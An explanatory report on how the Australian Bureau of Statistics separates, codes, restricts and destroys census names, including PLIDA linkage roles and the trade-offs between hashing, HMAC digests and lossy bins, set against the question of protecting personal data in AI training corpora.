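# Storing names apart from data: the Australian census scheme and personal data in AI training corpora

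## What the census scheme does and what an AI training corpus is

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS), Australia's national statistical agency, runs a compulsory census every five years. It has asked for names in every census since 1911. Their uses include catching duplicate forms and matching census records with other data, according to the agency's *2026 Census Privacy Statement*. The law forbids the ABS from publishing anything likely to identify a person, and a further scheme stores names apart from answers inside the agency. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also hold personal information, in the text, images and records they use to train their models. Can a scheme built for census records protect the people whose data trains AI models?

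In June 2025, the consultancy IIS Partners held roundtables for the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Census 2026 Privacy Impact Assessment (Phase 3)* (2025). Participants worried that AI tools would make it easier to identify the person behind a nameless record, and that census data outside ABS control might be used to train large language models, the kind of AI that writes text. In the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *ABS Response 2026 Census (Phase 3) Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025), the agency undertook to consider such risks whenever anyone proposes to share census data, and added that its internal data-sharing infrastructure gave no access to AI tools. The opening question of this report is instead about applying the method the ABS uses on its own records to the collections that AI developers already hold.

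### The scheme in four steps

The steps are to separate, code, restrict and destroy.

1. The ABS stores names and addresses apart from the other answers once it has finished processing the forms.
2. When it links a census record to records about the same person elsewhere, it replaces the name with a linkage code, a value derived from the name.
3. It gives each member of staff only the information that their task requires, and researchers see neither names nor codes.
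4. It destroys the names and addresses by a set date.

The separate storage and the limits on staff both follow from one rule, the separation principle. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Keeping integrated data safe* (2026) defines this as a rule that nobody can view personal identifiers at the same time as analytical information such as occupation or income. The newest records have not yet been separated in this way. By mid-October 2026, the agency had received close to 10.5 million household forms from the August census and was still processing them, according to its *Australians come together to complete the 2026 Census* (2026).

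The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) coded the names from the 2016 census, but the role of coding in the 2026 census is less clear. The ABS's *Privacy, confidentiality and security of Census data* (2021) sets out all four steps, including coding, for 2016. For 2026, the ABS describes separation, access controls and destruction (within 18 months for names and 36 months for addresses), but its privacy statement does not mention name codes. Practice has also changed in the Person Level Integrated Data Asset (PLIDA), a large collection that links census data to health, education and income records. According to the ABS, the staff who match records for PLIDA have worked since July 2025 with personal identifiers that arrive in their original form.

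### One person in two settings

Nerida Quilty, a fictional vet born on 14 March 1971, lives at 8 Mill Lane in Carrow Creek, a small country town that is also fictional. In the census, her details become one row of a table, with a column for each question, such as name, address, date of birth and occupation. The form also covers income, marital status, ancestry and long-term health conditions, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *2026 Census Population and Housing Census Data Collection Notice* (2026).

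Suppose that a local news site ran this sentence in March 2026: "Carrow Creek's only vet, Nerida Quilty, turned 55 on Saturday and was back at the showgrounds on Monday, five weeks after her hip operation." A program that gathers web pages for a training corpus, the collection from which an AI model learns, copies the page along with millions of others. The sentence contains much the same kind of information as the census row, but no columns mark which words are the name, which reveal the birth date and which are medical. Nerida or someone in her household filled in the census form, but a reporter wrote the sentence, and Nerida may not know that it is in anyone's corpus. Some corpora, such as collections of hospital records, do consist of rows and are closer to the census.

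Nerida's full name with her address is a direct identifier, a detail that identifies one person by itself. So is an email address or a patient number. Her birth date, town and job are indirect identifiers, which single her out only in combination. Many Australians share her birthday and many are vets, but only one person in Carrow Creek fits both descriptions. In *Options for encoding names for data linking*, a report the ABS commissioned from the University of Melbourne, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2018) warned that birth dates and suburbs alone could identify many households. In prose, indirect identifiers take looser forms. Anyone in the district knows who "Carrow Creek's only vet" is, and "turned 55 on Saturday", combined with the page's date, gives her exact birth date.

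Pseudonymising a record means replacing its direct identifiers with codes or invented values and keeping the rest. Nerida Quilty might become 417 in the census row and Helen Marsh on the web page. The hip operation and the mention of the town's only vet would stay in either case. The replacement may also be reversible by design, so that anyone with a lookup table from pseudonyms to real identifiers can undo it. Oualha (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy techniques for AI, describes organisations that keep such a table under strict access rules.

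"De-identified" is a legal term with a stricter standard. In Australian law, information is personal when it is about someone who is "identified or reasonably identifiable", and de-identified when it no longer is. Deleting the name from Nerida's row does not de-identify it if someone could still reasonably identify her from her birth date, town and job. The Australian Bureau of Statistics uses a related word, "unidentified", for the PLIDA data it gives to analysts. Under its *PLIDA Privacy Statement*, the agency must remove or alter direct identifiers and manage combinations of other details. It also controls access to the data.

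Re-identification means working out whom a record or text without names is about. For example, someone might have Nerida's census row, with her name and street address removed, and then come across the news page. The birth date, town and job all match, so they can connect the name on the page to the income in the row. They now know Nerida's income, which they couldn't have learned from either source alone.

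### The corpus and the model

The census scheme deals with stored records. An AI developer also has stored records, but training produces a model from them. Understanding why this difference matters requires a rough idea of what training does.

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, which are values that training adjusts. Oualha writes it as f(x, θ), where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is a prediction of what comes next. Before training starts, software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then receives the tokens up to some point in a document and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program computes a penalty, normally the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually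 came next. It then changes the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. For large models, this process repeats over trillions of tokens.

Suppose a model is predicting the token after "Carrow Creek's only vet, Nerida" in the news sentence, and that "Quilty" is, for simplicity, a single token. The penalty is about 10.8 if the model gives "Quilty" a chance of 1 in 50,000, and about 0.7 if it gives it a chance of 1 in 2. Each pass over the sentence adjusts the parameters to make "Quilty" more likely, and does the same for "hip" and "operation" a few words later. Most of what the model learns is far more general, such as grammar, or that news reports tend to include a person's age. But training doesn't treat facts about private people separately, so a better guess at Nerida's surname lowers the penalty in the same way as a better guess at a verb ending.

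When training ends, the developer has a corpus and a model. The corpus is a set of files in which anybody with access can search for "Nerida Quilty" and delete the sentence or the whole page. The model is a file of numbers, called parameters. It does not store her sentence as text, and a search for her name would find nothing. Deleting the news page, or even the whole corpus, after training leaves the parameters unchanged, and the model works exactly as before. The developer can also sell the use of the model to customers who never see the corpus. Oualha describes the parameters as a complex mixture of the whole training dataset, which is why it is difficult to remove one item from them directly. Image generators train on a different task, with pictures instead of sentences, but their developers also end up with a corpus and a set of parameters.

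A model may still be able to complete the sentence about Nerida. Memorisation is when a model retains specific training data in a form that someone can draw out, and extraction is getting the model to output that data. How often either happens has to be measured by experiment. The census also produces published tables that are separate from its records, but ABS staff decide what each table counts and can check every cell before release. Nobody writes a model's parameters by hand or checks them in that way.

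### Three attackers

Whether a protection works depends on who is trying to get past it. Culnane and colleagues gave the example of an envelope marked "confidential", which keeps well-behaved people from reading the letter but doesn't stop a snoop. They advised the ABS to define what its attacker could do before choosing how to code names. Three kinds of attacker cover most of what can go wrong with Nerida's data.

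An insider with partial access has a legitimate login to some of the data and wants to learn more than the job requires. At the ABS this could be a staff member who handles names and is curious about a neighbour's income. At an AI company it could be an engineer who cleans one portion of the corpus. The scheme can only limit what insiders learn if their access is partial. Culnane and colleagues noted that none of the coding methods they examined was secure against a compromised "Linker", the role that matches records, because the Linker receives the incoming dataset with names in plain text.

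A thief copies the files, either by breaking in from outside or by finding data left exposed, and can then take as long as needed to analyse them alongside any other available information. The ABS reported that it repelled about 1 billion attempted cyber attacks during the 2021 census, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Cyber Security Readiness for the 2026 Census* (2026). The same audit found in May 2026 that the agency still had key vulnerabilities to fix before the August census. A thief could steal an AI developer's corpus, its parameter file, or both. Oualha calls someone who holds the parameters a white-box adversary, meaning one with full access to the model's internals.

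The last attacker is a user who sees only what the organisation releases. For the census, this is a reader of the published tables or an approved researcher who analyses records without names. For a model, it is usually a person who types questions into a chatbot, whom Oualha calls a black-box adversary. Some developers, however, publish the model's parameters, which gives any user the same access as someone who stole them.

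The census steps have different attackers in view:

| Census step | Intended to stop | How |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | The insider, and a thief who reaches only one store | Either one gets names without answers, or answers without names |
| Code | The insider who matches records, and a thief who copies the matching files | Codes stand where the names stood |
| Restrict | The insider, and the researcher who uses released records | Staff see what their role requires; researchers get no names or codes, and the ABS assesses their outputs |
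| Destroy | A thief or insider who arrives after the date | The ABS no longer holds the names |

Encryption and access monitoring add protection against theft at every stage. Storing names apart or destroying them does little to protect against readers of published tables, who never see the names. For that, the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) relies on changing the data before release. In the ABS assessment, IIS Partners listed techniques that include limiting the number of variables, merging categories that contain few people, swapping values between records and leaving some table cells blank.

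## How the Australian Bureau of Statistics separates, restricts and destroys names

The ABS counts its time limits for keeping names and addresses from census night, 11 August 2026. It may keep names until 11 February 2028 and addresses until 11 August 2029. While the ABS holds them, their safety depends on where it stores them and which staff can see which information.

### From the form to separate stores

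Nerida Quilty's completed census form has her name and address on it, alongside her income and health conditions. The Australian Bureau of Statistics keeps these together for a while because it needs names for some of the processing, for example to notice when it has two forms for the same person. In its 2026 privacy statement, the Bureau commits to storing names and addresses apart from the other answers "once processing is complete", but it doesn't set a date for that.

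According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics, processing ended about 18 months after census night in the censuses before 2016. If processing the 2026 forms took as long, the agency would be separating names at about the time it has to destroy them. Separate storage would then add almost no protection for names, though it would still add a lot for addresses. Processing may well be faster this time, because in October the agency expected more than 85 per cent of responses to come in online, and online forms don't need scanning.

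Until the ABS separates names from the rest of the census data, other safeguards must protect both. The ABS encrypts census data in transit and in storage, which protects the data if someone intercepts a transmission or steals a disk. Encryption does little against a staff member with a valid login, because the system decrypts the data for them. To guard against insiders, the agency relies on access controls, logs of system activity and the law. Its staff are bound to secrecy for life, and a breach can bring up to two years in prison, a fine of roughly A$25,000, or both. The ABS also restricts some work areas to certain staff and undergoes a formal security assessment every year.

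The ABS also uses contractors to handle census information. They print and mail the paper forms, run the contact centre and supply technical support. The Privacy Act applies to them, and they may not use the information for anything else.

For 2016, the ABS promised to store names separately from both addresses and the other answers. Someone who broke into one store would have had names without addresses, or the reverse. The 2026 statement commits the agency only to storing names and addresses separately from everything else, not from each other.

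### One record through the linking roles

The ABS also uses names to link records, as it describes for PLIDA in *The PLIDA Governance Guide* (2026). Suppose a research team wants to know whether country vets earn less after surgery. The team needs Nerida's occupation from the census, her income from tax records, and her operation from claims to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

The agency that supplies the Medicare claims sends two files, each to a separate area of the ABS. One file has names, addresses and birth dates, and the other has the claims. In this example, the number 58213 marks Nerida's line in both.

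A staff member acting as both librarian and linker opens the file of names. They tidy it, changing "8 Mill Ln" to "8 Mill Lane", for example, and then look for Nerida in the Person Linkage Spine, a list the ABS built from Medicare, welfare and income tax records. It covers 39.87 million people who lived in Australia at some time between January 2006 and June 2025. Some of the matching is deterministic, so chosen details must agree exactly. The rest is probabilistic. Software weighs the details that agree against those that don't, so it can still match a record with a misspelt surname. If Nerida is person 7041 in the Spine, the result is a line that pairs 58213 with 7041. The linker has seen her name, address and birth date, but not her claims.

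The ABS links a person's census and tax records by matching each to the Spine. PLIDA has 37 core datasets, so this method takes 37 rounds of linkage, whereas matching every pair of datasets separately would take 666.

An assembler then receives the pairings and the files without names, and joins the files using encrypted identifiers. The assembler can see that a certain vet had a hip operation and what she earned, but not that she is Nerida Quilty. The analyst gets a file with only the variables the project is approved to use.

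| Role | What the person saw before July 2025 | What the person sees now |
|---|---|---|
| Librarian | Original names, addresses and birth dates, which the librarian turned into codes | The ABS has merged this role with the linker's |
| Linker | Codes in place of the identifiers | Original names, addresses and birth dates |
| Assembler | Linkage results and analytical data, without names | The same |
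| Analyst | Approved variables only | The same |

The ABS described an even stricter version when it sought official accreditation to link government data. In its *Application for accreditation as an Integrating Authority against the interim accreditation scheme* (2012), a librarian could run software on the data but not look at it. The agency has since moved towards letting the people who prepare and match records see plain names.

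The consultant Maddocks concluded in the ABS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update 2024-25 Person Level Integrated Data Asset* (2025) that merging the two roles added no privacy risk. Neither role had ever had access to analytical data, and the combined role wouldn't either, so the separation principle still held. The ABS expected the change to make linking more efficient and its decisions about matching better informed. But Maddocks warned that people might see the merger as weakening privacy protection, and recommended that the ABS publish its reasons. The PLIDA Board, on which seven government agencies sit, agreed in its *Response to 2024-25 PLIDA Privacy Impact Assessment Update*, and the reasons are now on the ABS website.

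The Maddocks argument is right about the separation principle but understates the risk. It assumes that a file of names reveals nothing sensitive by itself, which depends on the file's source. PLIDA's linkages have included data from the Cancer Institute of New South Wales, and the ABS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update 2025 Person Level Integrated Data Asset* (2025) covers detailed justice data. Anyone who matches the names on a list of cancer patients learns who has had cancer, even without seeing their medical data. The librarian could already learn this, but the merger extends the risk to the staff who do the matching, who would not have learned it if they saw only codes.

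The principle also concerns what a person can see at one time. Someone who moves from linking to assembly could remember a few names, but a more likely failure is that their old permissions stay active. The ABS audits access to these roles twice a year, so a permission that someone forgot to cancel might last up to six months.

### How researchers get access

Researchers outside the ABS can also analyse PLIDA data. The ABS controls their access under the Five Safes framework, checking the people, the project, the setting, the data and the outputs separately.

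Applicants must work for government, a university or a public policy research institute, or have government sponsorship. They must take a training course, pass a test, and have either three years' experience in data analysis or an experienced researcher to vouch for them. The researcher and a responsible officer at their organisation each sign a legal undertaking. Someone who breaks the rules can be jailed or fined, and the ABS can ban the whole organisation.

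The research team then submits a proposal that lists the datasets it wants. The project must have a public benefit, and the ABS turns down anything meant for commercial gain or for checking whether people comply with the law. The custodian of each dataset, usually the agency that supplied it, decides whether the project can use it and has 20 business days to respond. PLIDA has around 120 custodians. They may let the ABS approve lower-risk projects for them, which can cut their assessment work by up to 90 per cent but also means that fewer people outside the ABS look at each proposal.

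Approved researchers work in the DataLab, a virtual desktop with no internet connection. The system records every session and logs which files a researcher opens. Researchers cannot move data between projects, and only ABS staff can bring files in or take them out. A researcher therefore cannot search online for "vet, Carrow Creek" from the same desktop or copy Nerida's row to a laptop, but one who grew up in Carrow Creek might recognise her from memory. The ABS can guard against that only with training, penalties and whatever changes it made to the data beforehand.

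Before loading a dataset, the ABS removes direct identifiers. It then tries to pick out people who would still be easy to recognise, in what it calls an "ethical hack process". It can make the data less detailed in response, either by replacing exact values with ranges or by top-coding, which puts every income above a ceiling into one category. If Nerida were the only vet of her age in the district, using a broader age group or a larger region would put her in the same category as other vets.

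The same check sometimes finds identifiers in the wrong fields, such as a person's name in a postal address field or contact details in a free-text box. So even in a scheme that stores data in columns, separation misses identifiers typed into running text, which makes up almost all of a corpus of web pages.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) strips linkage codes from linked files before analysis, because a researcher who had the codes might be able to work out names by testing likely ones. Neither ABS analysts nor outside researchers get the codes. Researchers can still join one person's records across datasets using mapping files that the ABS supplies, but they never see the information that linkers used to match those records.

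The team asks the ABS to release each result. Staff check everything that leaves the DataLab, including tables, program code and notes, and no row about an individual may be released. A table cell giving the income of vets in Carrow Creek would describe only Nerida, so the researcher would have to merge or suppress it. This checking is feasible because people can read the outputs. If staff clear something by mistake, researchers who receive it must follow the ABS's directions, such as destroying the email. Researchers must also give two weeks' notice before publishing, during which custodians may comment but cannot veto publication.

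The ABS has begun to loosen some of these controls. In a pilot for government agencies, teams can request datasets for a broad purpose without tying them to a research question, and can release some results without the two-week wait, but a senior executive must sponsor the project. Researchers can also apply to use the DataLab from overseas. Maddocks pointed out that Australia may have trouble enforcing its privacy law or the researcher's undertaking there.

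### When the names are destroyed

In the censuses just before 2016, the ABS destroyed names and addresses when processing ended, about 18 months after census night. For 2016, it decided it could keep them for up to four years, until August 2020, with annual reviews of whether keeping them still benefited the community. It agreed to shorter limits for 2021. The 2026 limits are 18 months for names and 36 months for addresses. The ABS also uses the addresses to improve its national address register and plan future censuses.

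Anyone can make one large exception by choosing to have their census information placed in the Census Time Capsule. The National Archives of Australia then holds it for 99 years, and nobody may open it before 2125. The person cannot reverse the transfer after it has taken place.

In 2018, the ABS intended to keep the encoded 2016 names after deleting the originals, but its later account leaves unclear what happened to them. The ABS page on census privacy, dated July 2021, gives no end date for the codes and still describes the destruction of the 2016 names as a future event, eleven months after the deadline. For PLIDA, the ABS states explicitly that it deletes identifiers such as names and addresses when it no longer needs them, but keeps an encoded version for future linking. If an attacker could turn those codes back into names, deleting the originals would protect people much less than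 it seems to.

Destroying the census names leaves other copies of the same names in place. In the 2024–25 assessment, Maddocks referred to identified data in the Spine, which comes from Medicare, welfare and tax records. Once the ABS has linked Nerida's census row to person 7041, the row stays linked after her census form is gone. The agency could still trace the row to her name through two stores that no one may open together, so linked records still depend on the separation principle long after the destruction date.

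### The dispute over the 2016 census

The ABS had used census names and addresses to link data since 2006, but it could do so only until it destroyed them. In an October 2015 proposal to the agency's executives, the census program at the ABS (2015) recommended keeping addresses permanently, under the separation principle, and rated this a "medium privacy risk". The rating reflected how likely people filling in the forms were to be concerned, so it gives little indication of how likely a leak was or how much harm one could do. The proposal also reported that, in testing, people cared more about whether the ABS was open and consistent than about what it decided.

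The ABS asked for public comment that November. It based its case on the quality of the linked data. In its own research, encoded names and addresses had raised the share of records it could match. Missed matches do more harm when they are more common in some groups than in others. For example, researchers link death registrations to census records to estimate the life expectancy of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and people in remote communities are among the hardest to match. If their deaths are missing from the linked data, the estimate can be wrong. The ABS also argued that keeping the original names for longer would let it adopt better coding methods as they appeared and fit the codes to each new dataset. It noted that Canada and New Zealand keep the names from every census.

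Critics objected that people had given their names for a count, and that a lasting store of names could later be used for purposes nobody had mentioned on census night and would tempt thieves. The ABS answered that it would separate names from answers and use only codes for linking. That is a reasonable response to the fear of a curious employee, but it does less to address the worry about new uses, because a later government could tell the agency to link names to answers as long as it is still able to.

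The events of census night greatly intensified the argument. Four denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic, hit the online form, and the ABS took it down for most of the evening. Many people thought data had been stolen, and some still do. *Bogus story about 2026 census hack is wrong by 10 years*, Nicholas's fact check for the news agency AAP, cites the parliamentary inquiry that followed, which found that everyone involved agreed "that no personal data was incorrectly accessed or released". The outage was therefore a failure of the website and is not evidence for or against the safety of the stored names.

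The privacy assessment was a weaker point for the ABS because the agency had assessed its own proposal. The Senate committee that held the inquiry recommended that outsiders carry out these assessments for future censuses. The ABS committed to independent assessments and to wide consultation before any major change in how it handles personal information. It also dropped the four-year term but continued linking, which has grown a great deal since 2016.

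The objection about new uses has gained some force since then. In 2022, Parliament passed the Data Availability and Transparency Act, which allows agencies to share data for research, government policy and the delivery of government services, and overrides secrecy provisions in other laws. In the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) assessment of August 2025, IIS Partners examined what this could mean for the census. Under its operating principles, the ABS will not share identified personal information under the Act unless its head approves. It also prefers to keep shared data in systems it controls. IIS Partners considered these limits adequate, but the ABS set them itself and they allow an exception. People who filled in the 2016 form also could not have known about the later law.

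### The 2026 assessments and reported incidents

IIS Partners assessed the plans for the 2026 census in three phases, which ended in September 2023, November 2024 and August 2025. Overall, it considered that the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) was taking appropriate steps to meet its obligations under the Privacy Act. The ABS agreed to all six recommendations in the last report.

Two of the six recommendations concern compliance with the law. One is about the risks from AI when the ABS shares census data. The other is about administrative data, which other bodies collected for their own purposes. The ABS plans to add some of this data to the 2026 census, including records on income, government benefits, vehicles and solar panels. People might not know that the ABS receives this information, so IIS Partners recommended that the agency work with suppliers to make their privacy notices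 clearer. The names and addresses in administrative data arrive coded and hashed, separately from the rest. (A hash is a fixed-length value that software computes from the original.) The 2026 census therefore still uses codes, even though PLIDA's linkers now work with plain identifiers.

The extra variables make each record more useful but also more distinctive. Stakeholders told IIS Partners that this much detail might let someone re-identify people by accident. The consultancy advised handling the administrative data as personal information, even without names, because it covers so much.

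These assessments are independent, but within limits. The ABS hired the consultancy and drew up the list of topics for the final phase, which IIS Partners reviewed. That phase revisited the earlier ones only to check whether the ABS had acted on their recommendations. It also ended almost a year before census night, so it covers plans and systems, not how staff and contractors behaved once real forms arrived. IIS Partners recommended that contract managers confirm in writing that they have checked their contractors' privacy and security, to "close any possible gap between intention and action". The Australian National Audit Office still found key security vulnerabilities nine months later.

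The day after census night, a man claimed in a Facebook video that hackers had broken into the census database. He was reading from a news article about the 2016 outage, with the date removed. As of 2 September 2026, Nicholas had found no credible reports that anyone had hacked the 2026 census data, and the ABS could still hold the names for another 17 months.

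## Replacing names with linkage codes

For the 2016 census, the ABS promised to turn each name into a code "in a way that is not reversible". It would use a cryptographic hash function, which always gives the same value for the same input, and keep the codes after deleting the names. Its advisers at the University of Melbourne, Culnane and colleagues, replied that nobody could keep this promise if it was taken literally.

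### Why matching codes are reversible

Suppose the ABS holds a census file in which every surname has its own code, and a file of tax records arrives with surnames in plain text. To link the two, the ABS needs a procedure that checks whether a given surname matches a given code. Anyone who can run that procedure can take the code from a single census row and try every surname in the country until one matches, which reveals the name even if it appears nowhere in the tax file. Culnane and colleagues stressed that the method of coding makes no difference. A hash, an encrypted name and a random number with a lookup table all allow this search because they all allow the match.

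The ABS could respond by making the procedure depend on a secret, so that only a few people can run it, or by giving up exact matching and letting many names share a code. Either approach would require something other than a plain hash function.

An attacker can recover a hashed name by guessing it, even though nobody can work backwards from a hash function's output to its input. By modern standards, protection against guessing takes at least 2^128 possible inputs, a number with 39 digits, but Australians use fewer than 400,000 surnames. In a dictionary attack, the attacker hashes every name on a list and looks up the stolen codes in the results. At a seminar at the ABS, Culnane and colleagues used this attack to recover a volunteer's name in a few seconds after it had been hashed with the widely used function SHA-256. An AI developer who hashed the patient names in a set of medical records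 before training would leave those names open to the same attack.

An HMAC is a hash-based code that nobody can compute without a secret key. It stops the dictionary attack as long as the key stays secret, because the attacker can no longer build the table. But the same name with the same key always gives the same code, so common names give common codes. Smith is by far the most common surname in Australia, so an attacker can find the Smiths without the key by picking the most frequent code in the surname column. This frequency attack also gives good guesses for Jones and Williams, the next most common surnames.

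Some statisticians accept this risk. Shipsey and Plachta, in *Linking with anonymised data*, described how the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) hashes names together with a secret random value, called a salt, which serves as a key. They reasoned that an attacker who finds the code for Smith learns neither the salt nor any other name. They are right about the salt, but the attacker can also find other common surnames by counting, so the argument holds only for people with uncommon names.

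### Five ways to code a name

Culnane and colleagues compared five options, which differ mainly in what the ABS would have to keep secret.

The simplest method is to encrypt the names. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a name, but only someone with the private key can decrypt it. Good schemes also add randomness, so that two encryptions of "Smith" look different and nobody can identify common names by counting repeats. The linker would decrypt the census names whenever a new dataset arrived and compare them in plain text, so misspellings would cause no more trouble than they do without encryption. The secrecy of the names depends on the private key, which the ABS could divide among several people through secret sharing, so that nobody could decrypt a name until enough of them had combined their shares.

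Lossy encoding gives many names the same code. A crude version keeps only initials, turning Nerida Quilty into N and Q. The ABS's version sorts names into numbered bins. Software hashes the name, treats the result as a number, divides it by the number of bins and uses the remainder as the bin number. With 1,000 bins, if the hash of "Quilty" is a number ending in 362, Quilty goes into bin 362 with several hundred other surnames, so nobody can recover a single name from the bin number alone.

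The link between names and bins must still stay secret, and Culnane and colleagues warned that it could leak. Suppose a thief recognises Nerida's row from her birth date and town. The thief then knows the bin for Quilty and can mark every other row in that bin as a possible Quilty. A few such discoveries reveal part of the table of names and bins. Culnane and colleagues therefore recommended encrypting the other details used for linking too.

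The option they described in most detail applies an HMAC to several attributes at once. For each person, the ABS would store a set of codes, or digests, made from different combinations. With k as the secret key, their example combines the details like this:

```
Digest 1 = HMAC_k(birth year, first name, address)
Digest 2 = HMAC_k(address, surname, first name)
Digest 3 = HMAC_k(address, birth year, last country of residence)
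Digest 4 = HMAC_k(surname, birth year, first name)
```

When another dataset arrives, the linker computes the same digests from it and looks for exact matches. If Nerida has moved house, only the fourth digest matches. If a clerk has mistyped her surname, only the first and third match. If she has married, taken a new surname and moved in with her husband, none of the four match. The ABS would need further combinations to find her, and would have to create them before it deleted the names.

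Combining attributes also defeats the frequency attack, provided every digest is unique. There are many Smiths, but few with the same first name, birth year and address. Culnane and colleagues tested this on 2.9 million artificial records. First name and surname alone were unique for only about 60 per cent, so that combination was unusable. Adding birth year and sex raised the figure to 94.5 per cent, and adding a small geographic area raised it to 99.999 per cent. Even a few duplicates are a risk. A father and son with the same name at the same address would share a digest, which an attacker could look for, so the ABS would have to remove such records or drop the combination.

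The digests linked records well in the same tests. A desktop computer matched all 2.9 million records in under 15 minutes, whereas comparing every possible pair would have taken more than six days. The hardest case was a change of address. If the software accepted the first unique match it found, it linked 90.4 per cent of the people who had moved, and 98.2 per cent of those links were right. If it instead chose the record with the most matching digests, it linked everyone, but 6.3 per cent of the links were wrong. Each test changed only one detail, so real data would probably produce more errors.

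The HMAC key must stay secret, although stealing it would not reveal every name at once. The thief would also have to guess all the attributes in at least one digest. A thief who already knows Nerida's name and birth year needs only one attempt at Digest 4. Guessing blindly is harder, but 400,000 surnames, 5,000 first names and 100 birth years give only about 200 billion combinations (less than 2^38), too few to protect the names without a secret key.

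A more ambitious option gives every person an ID number. A table would connect names, addresses and birth dates to these numbers, and would not need to be secret. Stored datasets would contain only an encrypted ID. When a new dataset arrived, staff would match each name to an ID in plain text, remove the names, and then link the dataset to others using encrypted IDs. One way to compare two encrypted IDs is to add the same random amount to both before decrypting them. If the results are equal, the IDs were equal, but nobody learns what they were. The private key has to stay secret, since anyone who decrypted an ID could look up the person in the table.

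The last option is homomorphic encryption, which allows computers to calculate with encrypted data. The ABS could count how many letters differ between two encrypted names and decrypt only the count. "Quilty" and "Quilti" would give 1, which suggests a typing error. The decryption key could also decrypt the names themselves, so it must stay secret. It could be split among several people who never combine their parts. The obstacle is computing time. Shipsey and Plachta cited an experiment in which comparing two encrypted genetic sequences of eight letters took 27.5 seconds. The experimenters estimated that comparing sequences of 50 letters would take a day, and linking a census involves millions of comparisons.

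None of the five protects against a compromised linker, who sees the names in each new dataset. If the linker's computer matches "Nerida Quilty" in a tax file to a coded census row, whoever controls that computer learns whose row it is without breaking the code, since finding that match is the linker's job. If other agencies encrypted their files before sending them, ID numbers or homomorphic encryption might allow linking without anybody seeing the names. In the meantime, Culnane and colleagues advised the ABS to encrypt the census answers with a key that no linker has, and to shuffle the files so that nobody could match names to answers by their order.

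### Why the ABS chose bins

In *Options for Encoding Name Information for use in Record Linkage*, Campbell, Hansen and colleagues (2018) explained the agency's choice to its Methodology Advisory Committee. They had narrowed the options to lossy encoding and HMAC digests. They acknowledged that the Melbourne team preferred HMAC for security reasons, but proposed lossy encoding, mostly because it suited how the ABS links records.

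One difficulty was that the ABS could not add new digests after deleting the names, so it would have had to predict which combinations future projects might need or store a very large number of them. A bin number avoids this problem because it is a separate column, which linkers can combine with whatever else a dataset contains.

Digests also interfere with the scores that software uses in probabilistic linking. In *Privacy preserving linkage using multiple dynamic match keys*, Randall, Brown and colleagues give the score for agreement on a field as log(m/u), where m is the chance that two records of the same person agree on the field and u is the chance that records of two different people do. Suppose m is 0.95 for surnames, half a per cent of Australians are Smiths, and one in a million is a Quilty. Using base-2 logarithms, agreement on Smith scores log₂(0.95/0.005), or about 7.6, and agreement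 on Quilty scores about 19.9. With 2,000 equal bins, agreement on Quilty's bin scores only about 10.9. Bins therefore weaken the evidence from rare names considerably, but digests can prevent names from being scored at all, because if two digests of surname, birth date and sex differ, the linker can't tell whether the surnames agreed.

The wording of the promise mattered too. Campbell and colleagues argued that a code shared by many names is by definition impossible to reverse, whereas people might think the ABS could reverse an HMAC whenever it liked. Anyone with the key could indeed do that by guessing names. But this argument favours bins only if "reverse" means recovering a name from the bin number alone. The Melbourne team had also pointed out that bins, too, depend on a secret.

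The ABS had already tested lossy encoding. In a 2007 study, it sorted full names into 12,005 bins, used the bins to link a 2005 trial census to the 2006 census, and compared the results with links based on plain names. The binned version found 91.3 per cent of the plain-name links (its recall), and 96.3 per cent of the links it made matched plain-name links (its precision). Statistical analyses of the two linked files led to the same conclusions. The study didn't check accuracy separately for migrants or Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people.

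For the 2016 names, Campbell and colleagues used Medicare enrolments to measure how many people each combination of details would single out. They gave first names and surnames 2,000 bins each:

| Details used with sex, first name and surname | Unique with plain names | Unique with 2,000 bins per name |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest census area (mesh block) | 99.08% | 97.72% |
| Small area (SA1) | 98.94% | 97.46% |
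| Larger area (SA2) | 96.18% | 90.99% |
| Full birth date | 99.62% | 98.39% |

Bins worked almost as well as names when the linker also had a birth date or a precise location. They did noticeably worse when the linker had only a larger area, and adding bins helped little. Using 10,000 bins per name gave 92.08 per cent, and using 50,000 gave no improvement. Campbell and colleagues proposed about 1,000 bins for each name but left the final number to further testing.

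They also planned to code first names twice, once with the spelling corrected and once in a standard form, so that "Jonno" would become "John". They asked the committee whether storing several versions might weaken security. It would to some extent, because an attacker could rule out any first name that didn't fit both codes.

The committee supported the general approach in November 2017, and the ABS then used it for the 2016 names, according to the ABS's *Information paper* on the method. That announcement does not give the number of bins.

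### How many people share a pair of bins

With 2,000 bins for first names and 2,000 for surnames, there are 2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million possible pairs of bins. In a population of 26 million, about 6.5 people share each pair on average. A thief who knew only Nerida's two bin numbers would usually find several people who matched them.

Sex and birth date would distinguish almost everyone who shares a pair of codes. Two sexes and 80 years of birth dates make 2 × 80 × 365 = 58,400 combinations. Dividing the average of 6.5 people per pair by 58,400 gives roughly 0.0001, so about one person in 9,000 would share all four details with somebody else. With 1,000 bins per name, each pair would have 26 people on average, and about one person in 2,200 would share all four.

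The Medicare figures were worse than this. With 2,000 bins, 1.61 per cent of records, or about one in 62, were not unique. Much of the difference comes from the assumption that names fall evenly into bins, which real names do not. Suppose again that half a per cent of people are Smiths, and that 2 per cent have the most common first name. About 2,600 people would then share that pair of bins, instead of 6.5. First names also go in and out of fashion, so most of those people might be the same sex and born within the same 30 years. If their birth dates were spread over those 30 years, about one in five would share a birth date with someone else in the group.

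A bin also does less to hide a person's name when some names are much more common than others. In this example there are 130,000 Smiths, while an average bin holds 13,000 people. If the other names in Smith's bin add up to an average bin, about nine in ten people there are called Smith, so a thief who guesses "Smith" for every row in that bin will usually be right. Culnane and colleagues simulated simple binning with 10, 50, 100 and 500 bins, and Smith was in the largest bin every time.

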